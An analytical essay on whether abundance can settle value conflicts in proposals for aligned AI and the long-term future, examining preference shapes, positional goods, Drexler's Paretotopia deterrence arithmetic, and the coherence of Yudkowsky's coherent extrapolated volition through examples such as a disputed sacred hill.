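# How far proposals for aligned AI and the long-term future depend on abundance to settle conflicts of values

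## When would more resources settle a disagreement?

In discussions of advanced AI and the long-term future, abundance means having many times today's resources per person, though some things may still be scarce. Many writers who propose goals for a powerful AI, or ways to arrange a distant future, count on abundance to let people with different values live side by side. They reason that people fight over things that run short, so they should fight less when there is more to go around. Whether that holds depends on what people are fighting over.

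More resources can settle a disagreement when they can provide more of what both sides want. If two people each want the only house for sale in a town, building another house ends the dispute. But if two people of different religions each want the town's only temple site, a hill that both hold sacred, neither will accept a bigger temple on the next hill. Even if both became a hundred times richer, they could still want the same hill, and they would have more money to spend on a legal fight over it.

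### Goods that more production can and cannot supply

Houses, land, food and energy are rival goods, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others. Ideas are non-rival, so once chemists know the formula for a drug, a thousand factories can use it at the same time without leaving less of it for anyone. People still quarrel over non-rival goods because owners can charge for them, as studios charge for films that cost almost nothing to copy. More production would not end those quarrels, because they are about permission to use the goods.

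A positional good is one whose worth depends on having more or better than others. In the Middle Ages the leading families of San Gimignano, in Tuscany, built about eighty towers, mainly to display their power and wealth. A family that added ten metres to its tower gained standing only until its neighbours did the same.

The economist Fred Hirsch gave these goods their name. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that growth can never satisfy the wish for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership, and that extra output does less for people as these wishes matter more to them. He used the term broadly enough to include land for suburban houses, whose total nobody can increase. Some later economists use it only for rank. This narrower sense is more useful for thinking about the far future, because first place would remain scarce even if explorers found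 more land.

So the rival goods divide again. Builders can multiply houses. They cannot multiply the hill.

### How much would be enough

Even where production can supply more of a good, a dispute may continue because the parties have no point at which they would stop wanting it. Three shapes of preference cover most of the cases:

- **Satiable:** a finite, fairly small amount of resources satisfies the preference almost fully.
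- **Logarithmic:** every doubling of resources is worth as much as the doubling before it.
- **Linear:** twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

The table shows what a person with each kind of preference gains from a tenfold rise in resources, and then from a second tenfold rise. The formula for the satiable case is one simple choice among many. It defines one unit as the amount of resources that leaves the person half satisfied. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

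| Preference | Value of r units | Gain from 1 to 10 units | Gain from 10 to 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | r / (r + 1) | 0.41 (50% satisfied to 91%) | 0.08 (91% to 99%) |
| Logarithmic | log₁₀ r | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | r | 9 | 90 |

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates a logarithmic scale, on which going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for a scenario in which the world has a thousandfold gain to share, contrasts this with a plain count of resources. When two actors divide a fixed total, whatever one gains the other loses.

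The shape of a party's preferences determines how much it could gain by taking the other side's share. Suppose two parties have one unit each, and growth then gives them a hundred units to divide equally. A party with a satiable preference is 98% satisfied with fifty units and would be 99% satisfied with all hundred, so it has little reason to fight for the other half. A party with a linear preference would double the value of its holdings by seizing the other half, just as it would have before the growth.

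For people with logarithmic preferences, seizing the other half is still worth one doubling, and a doubling is worth the same at fifty units as at one, so growth does not reduce the gain from winning. If abundance makes these people less willing to fight, it does so by giving them more to lose. In a war that threw both sides back from fifty units to one, each would lose between five and six doublings, while victory would gain it only one.

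The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction among moral values as well as personal wants. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) calls some human values resource-satiable and contrasts them with theories such as hedonistic utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the total happiness in them. On that theory, one more happy mind adds as much to a world with ten billion as to a world with ten, so no amount of resources is ever enough.

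Bostrom concludes that, to the extent that human values are satiable, it may matter more that an AI with astronomical resources gives them some weight than that it gives weight to nothing else. In one example, an AI that mainly wants to make paperclips holds a hundred billion galaxies and is willing to trade up to a billion of them to AIs elsewhere in the universe. Bostrom cuts the benefit to humans to 1% three times over, to allow for bad bargains and for trading partners who mostly don't care about people, and a thousand galaxies are still left for human use. Anyone who wants a house, a city or a planet could have one. But a hedonistic utilitarian who sees no value in paperclips would consider 99.999999% of the galaxies wasted.

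### Four kinds of conflict

What do the two people on the sacred hill disagree about? Perhaps each wants only a decent place to pray. Perhaps each wants the universe to contain as much worship of the true god as possible. One of them may want the taller spire, or may want the other to stop worshipping a false god, on this hill or anywhere else. These are four different conflicts, and a mediator with unlimited funds could settle the first with ease and would struggle with the rest. (If the hill itself is what matters to them, the money does not help even with the first.)

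More resources would do the most to settle conflicts over what people want for their own lives, such as houses, incomes and medical care. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine machines that far surpass human thinking and can replace almost all human labour. For 5% of world output to give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and much else, they calculate that output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

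More resources could fail to settle a disagreement for two reasons. First, abundance depends on resources per person, and the population can grow. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that average income falls back towards subsistence, however large the economy, unless societies control how many new minds are created. Second, some purely selfish wants have no limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with different values could reach a very good future, gives the examples of someone who considers 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000 and someone who collects galaxies for the sake of owning them.

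Some disagreements are about what the world as a whole should contain rather than about people's own lives. For example, some people would fill the universe with happy minds, while others would keep its most beautiful regions untouched. Growth can settle such a conflict if a limited amount of resources can satisfy one side. In an example from Forethought, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, and both get almost everything they wanted.

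Two linear preferences are much harder to reconcile. Forethought describes two believers, Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters but disagree about which deity deserves it. No single activity worships both, so any resources Annie's side uses are unavailable to Bob's. Ten times the resources would give each of them ten times as much worship, but each would still think half of the total went to the wrong deity.

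Growth may also move people from the first conflict into the second. Someone who has bought all the comfort they can use will spend any extra money on whatever they still want more of. Forethought argues that sufficiently rich people will therefore spend most of their resources on the preferences that satiate most slowly, and it doubts that those preferences will always be altruistic. If that is right, the wealth that ends a conflict over housing could also fund a larger one over religion. This argument is based on how quickly different wants satiate, not on observations of very rich people, but it seems sound so long as people have at least one want that satiates slowly.

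More resources would not settle a disagreement over a positional good, where each party wants to rank above the other. Forethought gives the example of a person who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a cosmic rival has. Growth lets both of them build more, but one will still have fewer than the other.

**How other people live.** A preference about others' lives is a wish that other people live, or do not live, in a certain way, wherever they are. A vegetarian who thinks slaughter is wrong will still think so if the slaughterhouse moves to another continent or another star. This wish could perhaps be satisfied fully with almost no resources, since closing a slaughterhouse takes very few. Yet having more resources may not help, because someone else wants the opposite.

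Bostrom and his co-authors describe a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and a little about animals. In a poor society, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the society grows richer, the price of meat matters less, and any concern for animals above zero is eventually enough for the planner to discourage factory farming. They call the general attitude epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It means that those in control give at least a tiny share of resources to values that a tiny share would satisfy. But Bostrom and his co-authors apply the idea to values that meet "no direct opposition" and lose out only because resources are limited.

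The planner's case meets that condition because its consumers want cheap meat, and none of them wants animals to suffer. Bostrom and colleagues add that good meat substitutes should remove the conflict altogether. The condition fails when a village's yearly festival centres on killing a bull and campaigners want no such festival to exist anywhere. Substitutes can replace the meat, but no amount of wealth can let the villagers keep their festival and also give the campaigners a world without it.

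More resources should settle a disagreement when the parties want things that someone can make more of, a finite amount would nearly satisfy at least one side, and neither side minds the other getting what it wants. The last condition is the easiest to overlook because it isn't about quantity.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

Three questions follow for anyone proposing how an aligned AI should act among people who disagree, or how those people should share the long-term future.

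1. *What does abundance do in the proposal?* It may pay for a minimum income, supply each group with territory, or give everyone too much to lose for a fight to be worthwhile. If the proposal would work just as well in a poor world, abundance does nothing in it, and that is a point in the proposal's favour.
2. *Which of the four conflicts does it address?* A scheme that ends poverty has dealt with shares for people's own lives and may have left the other three where they were. That is no fault in a scheme whose authors promised only to end poverty.
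3. *What happens if energy, space or status stays scarce?* Energy and space are rival goods, and people with linear preferences would use any finite quantity of them. Status is positional, so its scarcity does not depend on how much anyone produces. Some proposals would merely deliver less under these conditions, and others would stop working.

A proposal can rely on abundance explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Bostrom and colleagues rely on it explicitly, stating how much the economy has to grow before 5% of it is enough. A plan that grants every community its own territory but doesn't specify who gets the coast relies on abundance implicitly, and readers have to work out how much land it needs. If the two claimants to the hill agree to worship there on alternate days, their arrangement needs no growth, but each has to tolerate the other's worship.

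## Drexler's Paretotopia: a thousandfold gain to share

Eric Drexler explicitly builds his proposal on abundance. He argues that if advanced AI is about to make everyone vastly richer, rival powers will have more to gain from making sure that happens than from fighting over who gets the larger share. Drexler (2018) set out the argument in a talk in London, and he restated it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an August 2024 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

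The name combines "utopia" with the economist's Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Drexler's definition is slightly looser: a Paretotopian outcome leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off. In the talk, he asks for policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, rather than for a single ideal society.

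Drexler expects the wealth to come from automation. AI systems would take over research and engineering, then production, and much of their output would go into expanding production further. He gives the thousandfold rise as an example of where this could lead. The section on physical limits covers whether energy and materials allow it.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold rise

Drexler starts with two actors (people, companies or states) who divide a total of 1. Suppose each holds half. While the total stays fixed, their interests are directly opposed.

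Next, the total grows by half, to 1.5. At the 3.5% a year that Drexler gives for the world economy, this would take about twelve years. Both sides can now gain, since an equal split gives each 0.75. But if one side takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. Each side could therefore gain a lot by taking most of the total, and would lose a lot if the other side did so.

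Then the total grows to 1,000. An equal split gives each side 500. If one side takes 90%, the other still gets 100, which is two hundred times its original holding. In the talk Drexler points out that this reverses which kind of greed is worse for the rival. After the 50% rise, a side that took all the growth would leave its rival where it started, while a side that took 90% of the total would ruin it. After the thousandfold rise, taking 90% of the total leaves the rival better off than taking all the growth would. The two are equal when the total reaches five times its original size, because a tenth of it is then what the rival began with.

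The last step in Drexler's argument is that "greed brings risk," because a party that reaches for nearly everything starts an avoidable conflict and might lose what it would have had by sharing. Since a reasonable share is worth almost as much to it as the whole, its best course is to aim for a division that the others consider fair. Drexler thinks that if everyone expected such a rich future, a plan to fight over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd.

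### How much risk deters a grab?

A small calculation makes the last step more exact. Two sides each hold half of a total of 1, and the total is about to grow to G. Each side can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90% of it. A side that tries and fails keeps only its original 0.5.

For a side with logarithmic preferences, accepting half is worth ln G more than staying at the start. A successful grab is worth ln G + ln 1.8, because 90% is 1.8 times as much as half, and ln 1.8 is about 0.59. If p is the chance of failure, the grab is worth trying only when

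(1 − p)(ln G + 0.59) > ln G, which means p < 0.59 / (ln G + 0.59).

The table gives the chance of failure at which a grab stops being worthwhile for this side and for two others, one with linear preferences and one that cares only about its percentage of the total.

| Total after growth | Logarithmic | Linear | Only the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% | 100% |
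| 1,000 | 8% | 44% | 100% |

The logarithmic column supports Drexler. A side that expects a 50% rise would take the gamble even if it thought failure more likely than success. If it expects a thousandfold rise, a 10% chance of failure is enough to deter it. Much of this effect remains even if scarce energy or land limits growth to tenfold, since a 20% risk of failure would still deter it. The argument therefore weakens gradually as expected growth shrinks.

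The linear column falls at first but never drops below four-ninths, or about 44%, however large the total becomes, because the extra 40% of the total grows in step with everything else. In this example, a side that cares only about its share gets half if it accepts and half if it fails, so no risk short of certainty deters it.

As in the previous section, growth does not shrink what the logarithmic side gains by winning. The step from 0.75 to 1.35 is worth 0.59, and so is the step from 500 to 900. But the value of the peaceful half grows, from 0.41 after the 50% rise to 6.9 after the thousandfold one.

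So everything depends on p, and p depends largely on whether the other side resists. Here abundance also works against Drexler, because growth gives the other side more to lose by resisting, just as it gives the greedy side more to lose by grabbing. Suppose one side has announced that it is taking 90%, and the other can submit or fight for an equal split, again falling back to 0.5 if it fails. After a 50% rise, submitting would leave it poorer than it began, so under these assumptions it should fight however poor its chances. After a thousandfold rise, submitting gives it 100, and with logarithmic preferences it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 77%.

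People sometimes turn down money to punish an unfair offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Players often refuse less than 20 to 30% of the sum. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they still do so when the sum is very large, using stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees (then about 41 cents to $410) in villages in northeast India. The researchers designed the game to draw out low offers. When the stake was about a month's income, players refused more than a quarter of the offers. When it was about a year's income, they refused one offer in 24. Proposers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose.

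Twenty-four decisions is a small sample, and villagers dividing an experimenter's money are in a very different position from governments with armies. The result for proposers also conflicts with a meta-analysis of 31 studies, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), which found that larger stakes had almost no effect on the share offered in the ultimatum game, though laboratories can rarely afford large sums. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, offers fell slightly as stakes rose, and fell further when the difference in stakes was larger. This is at least consistent with Drexler's claim that people share more readily when they could lose something by making a greedy offer. It also suggests that a party nobody can refuse may offer a smaller share as the total grows.

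A country might get into that position without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do the work, so that output can buy more labour and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then pull away from the rest until it produced over 90%. Forethought considers this plausible but uncertain, mainly because other countries could copy the leader's technology. Drexler's deterrent would be weak here, because the leader would reach 90% by declining to trade or share its inventions. Other countries might still attack to stop it, a possibility that Forethought sets aside.

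### One decision, seen from the present

Drexler goes further than the calculation, writing that the difference between 50% and 90% comes to look small "as seen from the initial position". His reason, given in a footnote, is that most people who live on $100,000 a year would care far more about the first of the two doublings compared in the previous section, from $100,000 to $200,000, than about the second, from $100 million to $200 million, although a logarithmic scale counts them as equal.

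He is probably right about most people, and he concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person looks at it. But a simpler explanation is that the value of money may flatten out faster than a logarithm, as it would for someone whose wants a few million dollars could satisfy. If wants run out, people who already have a hundred million dollars will still see a second hundred million as unimportant, but if the standpoint matters, they will look at the next doubling much as the person on $100,000 looks at theirs, and will no longer have that reason for restraint.

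The same footnote adds that the parties must face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose the economy grows 1,024-fold through ten doublings, and the two sides decide again at each doubling whether to share or grab. If a failed grab forfeits only the latest doubling, the risk of failure must be 46% each time to deter it. If they decide every year, at 3.5% growth, the risk must be about 94%. The total gain is just as large, but the required risk is higher because each decision puts only part of that gain at stake.

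It is hard to say how closely the real transition would resemble a single decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought essay, expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of technical progress into years or months. The gains would then fall within a single government's planning horizon, as Drexler's argument requires. But a government makes many decisions in a few months, and each could look like a chance to get slightly ahead without endangering most of the growth still to come.

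### When the growth is over

Suppose the transition goes well, each side holds 500 of a total of 1,000, and growth then stops or slows to a few per cent a year. Children grow up having known nothing else. If one side took 90% of the total, its holdings would rise from 500 to 900. With logarithmic preferences, that would raise its utility by 0.59, the same gain as from taking 90% when the total was 1.

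The transition changes how much an attacker loses if its grab fails. Before the transition, failure meant missing a thousandfold rise in wealth. Afterwards the wealth already exists, and a failed grab does not automatically destroy it. If the attacker would lose half of what it holds, a 46% chance of failure is needed to deter it. If it would lose a tenth, perhaps through sanctions, the chance needed is 85%. These percentages are the same whether the attacker holds 500 units or half a unit.

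The deterrent survives unchanged in one case. If a failed grab would still set the attacker all the way back to 0.5, because the war would wreck factories and power supplies on both sides, then an 8% risk is enough to prevent it, as before. Some of that danger would surely remain between powers with advanced weapons. But the peace would then depend on how destructive a war would be, as nuclear deterrence does today, and no longer on the prospect of further riches.

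The proposal still has some use, because treaties, inspections and courts are easier to set up when everyone expects to gain from them. A single period of shared interest might be long enough to build institutions that last. But they would have to be working before the growth ended, because people would then no longer have the incentive that led them to build the institutions, and so might not repair them.

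Drexler comes close to saying this himself in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays. He limits the claim to logarithmic preferences, greatly expanded gains and "a single, large move", and writes that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

### Drexler on status, power and defence

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* briefly lists some further considerations, the first of which is that some desires are satiable. This resolves the difficulty for parties with such desires, because a party that is almost fully satisfied by its half has little reason to fight for the rest, even after growth has stopped. It doesn't help with parties whose wants have no such limit, and one of them is enough to start a fight.

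Drexler also expects information goods, which are non-rival, to become more important. If people spent most of their lives on music, software and medical knowledge that anyone could copy, there would be less worth seizing, both during the transition and after it. The energy that runs the computers and any particular piece of land would still be rival.

Drexler concedes that the value people place on relative status "can limit goal alignment". He replies that vast resources reduce the problem to some degree, because everyone can have a high standard of living even if wealth is unequal. In the talk, he imagines billionaires still at the top, building starships, and the world's poor still at the bottom, with only orbital spacecraft, and he says he is serious.

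This has some merit as a way of winning over the rich. A plan that abolishes poverty and leaves the existing order of wealth in place threatens nobody's rank, so people at the top have less reason to block it. But it settles the contest for status by letting the present winners keep their places. Those below might accept the spacecraft and still resent the starships. The section on status covers experiments on how much people mind their relative income. Two powers that both want to be first, the case in the last column of the table, gain nothing from the offer.

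Drexler admits a related weakness in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). The essay assigns invented payoffs to two great powers. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. With these numbers, a bid for domination makes sense only for a power that puts its chance of losing below 2.5%. Drexler notes that the small gap between 95 and 100 is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc." If victory were worth 200 to a government that wanted a lost province back, that government would accept a risk of losing of up to 35%. The same problem applies to the two claimants to the sacred hill, whose dispute would not be settled by any increase in the 95 that left the hill undivided.

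The desire for power over other people is harder still to satisfy. The essay says that this "remains problematic" and treats it as a security problem, the main focus of Drexler's later work. He claims that one party's wealth need not endanger another if both can defend themselves reliably. He takes the framework from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states can escape an arms race more easily when defence has the advantage over attack and when each can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

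Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) describes how AI might bring this about. Automated industry would produce far more defensive systems than any existing offensive force could overcome, so each one would not have to be better than the weapon it faced. Meanwhile, rivals would inspect one another under agreed rules that let them learn what a weapon can do but keep other secrets hidden, which Drexler calls structured transparency. Once the old weapons were neutralised, inspection and the defences would prevent anyone from deploying new ones.

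If this worked, it would be a better answer than anything in the argument about gains, because it would raise the chance that a grab fails and keep it high after growth had stopped. It would even restrain a party with linear preferences, provided the chance of failure stayed above 44% while there was growth to lose. After that, the chance would have to be high enough to deter an attack given what the attacker would then lose by failing. It might also change what governments want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to argue that how much states care about doing better than their rivals depends on the constraints they face, as well as on their preferences. A government that fears invasion has a reason to watch its neighbour's share of the world's wealth, and it would have less reason to if invasion were hopeless.

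A party would keep trying to take the larger share only if it wanted that share for its own sake and would lose nothing by failing. Good defences could at least keep it from succeeding.

This part of the plan also depends on abundance, because mass-producing defences requires the factories. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler expects provably secure software to come first, followed by structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity, and then the ability to deploy new kinds of system at scale. Overwhelming, verifiable defences come last, since they depend on all the others. On this forecast, a country could use the factories to make offensive weapons for some time before the defences existed. Drexler warns in the same essay that a state that believed it was losing the race might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

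Drexler's remedy is for analysts and unofficial envoys from rival countries to draft agreements now, while their governments continue to compete. The governments would take up the drafts once events had discredited their existing plans. One advantage of this approach is that today's leaders would have to do very little. But besides covering weapons and inspections, the drafts would need to specify how the parties will settle disputes over their shares once there is no more growth to divide.

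## Coherent extrapolated volition

Drexler takes people's wants as given and expects growth to make sharing worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) that a very powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be, and should act where those wishes agree.

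Yudkowsky worried that any short list of moral rules would leave out most of what people care about, and that an AI built on one group's values would give everyone else a reason to fight over who programs it. So he asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building an AI and sincerely wanted to get it right. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He thought they would tell him the same, and he took the advice. This reason for cooperating would be just as good in a poor world, because it depends on people's fear of being wrong and of living under somebody else's rules.

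### What a person would want

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B. To extrapolate Fred's volition, an AI would start from a model of his mind and predict what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and better, were more the person he wishes he were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. The last condition means that the prediction includes what he would learn from living and arguing with them.

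In a harder case, Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his own plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, which takes into account Fred's wish to be a better person.

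Three measures describe how far an AI could rely on such a prediction:

- **Spread** is how uncertain the prediction is. Perhaps Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can learn today would settle it.
- **Muddle** is how far Fred's wishes contradict one another. If he gets a banana he won't want it, and if he gets none he will complain.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

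Yudkowsky calls these measures ad hoc and gives no formula for any of them.

### When the AI may act

The next step combines the extrapolated wishes of everyone alive. Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, when their wishes have little spread or muddle, and when no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

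The AI needs much less agreement to prevent a specific future than to bring one about, and the more specific the future people want to steer towards, the more of them have to agree on it. Spread, muddle and distance also weaken the case for bringing something about more than the case for preventing it. In Yudkowsky's example, our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

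If humanity's course depends on choices people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the AI should never guess, but should shut down safely or call a programmer. Yudkowsky supposed that people would want the AI to give civilization emergency first aid and would prefer to do the rest themselves.

### A starting point, and why it is collective

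All this describes what Yudkowsky calls an initial dynamic, the program that the AI runs first. It is meant to work out what humanity would want to come next, which could be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all.

He distinguishes this from CEV as a "Nice Place To Live", a world that people would live in, at least while they grew up. For that world he suggests a few background rules, similar to laws of nature and simple enough for anyone to learn. The rules would leave the details of individual lives alone.

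Yudkowsky confused the two purposes while writing the paper and left his correction in it. After the correction, the rules about coherence, including the lower bar for "no", applied mainly to the Nice Place to Live. If the initial dynamic forced people to compromise on everything, they might never agree to replace the requirement to compromise. He therefore thought a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the starting program entirely. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to repair, but a minority cannot count on a veto over the rewrite, where it would matter most.

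Yudkowsky thought giving each person a separate wish might make sense as a final arrangement. He rejected it as a starting point because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. People with separate wishes could not rewrite the rules that divide the world among them, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever. The programmers would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. An infant's wishes, extrapolated alone, might not include growing into a human adult.

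One correspondent worried that a collective procedure could coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that writing libertarian rules into the AI would also impose a choice on humanity, though he admitted that he would be wrong if libertarianism was correct. Individual wishes would not settle the dispute over the sacred hill, because if two people wished for the same hill, the programmers would still need a rule for conflicting wishes.

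### Would the wishes agree?

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect some agreement. People often disagree because they have their facts wrong, reason badly, or have impulses they would rather not have, and extrapolation should reduce all three. He added that hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other conflict, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King agree because both men loved everyone. He did not promise that this would be enough, since humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent.

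Some disputes would surely end this way. If one group claims the hill only because it believes a prophet is buried there, it may drop the claim once its members learn that the belief is false.

*Convergence and Compromise* gives abundance as one reason to expect much less agreement in the long run. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and Forethought points out that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both begin by curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might turn life into featureless bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second could consider worse than an ordinary life.

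Forethought adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they reflect more. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People who can redesign their own minds could diverge even further.

The main argument is a dilemma. If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, it would probably seem strange to most people, and many would not be moved to follow it. If there is no such truth, different people have little reason to arrive at the same view. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give initial intuitions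 relative to simple theories.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), starts from Yudkowsky's own views and reaches a similar doubt. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so that a powerful AI whose goals differed slightly from human ones could produce a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which people have perfect experiences inside simulations, but Yudkowsky gives this as an example of a future that has lost nearly all its value.

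Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of the city and end in different towns. People with utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all condemn stealing from the poor, but if they took those moralities to extremes, they would favor entirely different universes.

Carlsmith calls the claim that most humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doesn't conclude that they would diverge hopelessly, and he thinks that very many people, given such power, would make a good world. But he observes that people now live together partly because nobody has enough power to make everyone else find out. Nobody can yet run an extrapolation, so on both sides the case consists of examples and analogies. (The section on wealth and conflict reports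 what surveys show about values today.)

A more recent defence, the 2026 LessWrong essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, applies extrapolation to one person at a time. It concedes that humans might "radically diverge" as they reflect, but maintains that the great majority, dictators included, would want a universe full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways. It compares this outcome with an empty universe, or with what the extrapolated values of a random mammal or a current chatbot would produce. Even if the essay is right, two people could both want flourishing everywhere and still compete for the same galaxies, one to fill them with her descendants and the other with his.

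Readers argued over the same question in the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply from May 2026. One said that someone who dislikes beer could avoid it and never miss it, or drink it until they liked it and be glad they had, so where they end up depends on what happens to them. Another answered that such differences come from not having thought things through. If the first reader is right, more reflection would not remove all the differences, even among the values that one person could end up with.

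Defenders of CEV can reply that it never needed full agreement. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to produce a future near the best possible, a far higher standard than emergency first aid. Nearly everyone might want an end to painful diseases and a future without human extinction, whatever they would do with a galaxy. The rule about distance also helps, because the AI gives less weight to positive wishes that people would reach only after extensive extrapolation. The case against convergence therefore limits how much CEV would do, but doesn't show that it would do harm. The proposal depends on abundance for what CEV leaves undone.

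### Pizza, juice and the hill

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page that Yudkowsky edited with others for a reference site on AI, gives a more cautious version of the proposal. The editors consider CEV too difficult for a first superhuman AI. They suggest that the members of a project could agree in advance to use it for their second.

Proponents of coherent extrapolated volition use pizza to explain partial agreement. If people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to eat them but disagree about toppings, an aligned AI should stop the paperclip-maker and let people choose their own toppings. Nobody loses anything, because one person's mushrooms don't prevent another's pineapple. But this depends on having enough pizza. If the whole town had only one pizza, leaving people alone would mean letting them fight for it, or letting whoever was holding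 it eat it.

The next example involves some scarcity. Two people ask for juice, and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both would like. If there is none, the helper should look for kinds that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. The loser is mildly disappointed and can have another drink later.

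Now suppose that 30% of people want a temple to one god on the sacred hill, 30% want a temple to another god there, and the rest don't care. Both groups' wishes are strong and clear, and they survive extrapolation. Each temple has as many strong opponents as supporters, so the wishes do not cohere and the AI builds neither.

Yudkowsky's rule does not determine whether one of the groups would be stopped from building a temple for itself, because he sets no thresholds. The other group objects strongly, and the bar for preventing things is lower, but the builders object just as strongly to being stopped. If a strong objection from 30% is enough to block one temple, it is enough to block both, and neither is built. If it is not enough, the hill goes to whoever already holds it or can get it.

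The AI could still do something valuable by preventing a massacre on the hill. Almost everyone would presumably want this, and such a wish coheres in a poor world as well as in a rich one. However, if the AI only prevents violence, it also protects the present occupier from eviction. People who lost the hill in a war last year would not regard this as neutral.

The same rules can be tested on a dispute over galaxies. One group wants to fill every reachable galaxy with happy minds, and another, equally large and determined, wants to leave them untouched.

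| Rule | The hill | The galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Act only where wishes cohere | No action; the occupier keeps it | No action; whoever can send ships decides |
| Lower bar for preventing | If the objections are enough, no temple | If the objections are enough, no settlement |
| Look for something both accept, otherwise flip a coin | Worship on alternate days, or one side loses the hill | A division, or one side loses everything |

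The lower bar treats the two temple-builders alike, but it favours the people who want the galaxies left alone, because a veto gives them everything they asked for. This may be wise when a mistake would be irreversible, but it is still a bias towards one kind of value, as someone who considers each unborn happy mind a loss would point out.

Tossing a coin for galaxies is no better than dividing them, and often much worse. Suppose two sides are dividing a hundred units, and each cares only about how many it gets. With the satiable preference from the first section, an equal division leaves each side 98% satisfied, while a coin toss for the whole gives each an even chance of being 99% satisfied or not satisfied at all. With linear preferences, both methods give each side fifty units on average. A coin toss is necessary only for something indivisible, like the hill. Arbital's coin toss is easy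 to accept because only a glass of juice is at stake, but whoever loses the hill may have to watch what they consider sacrilege for the rest of time.

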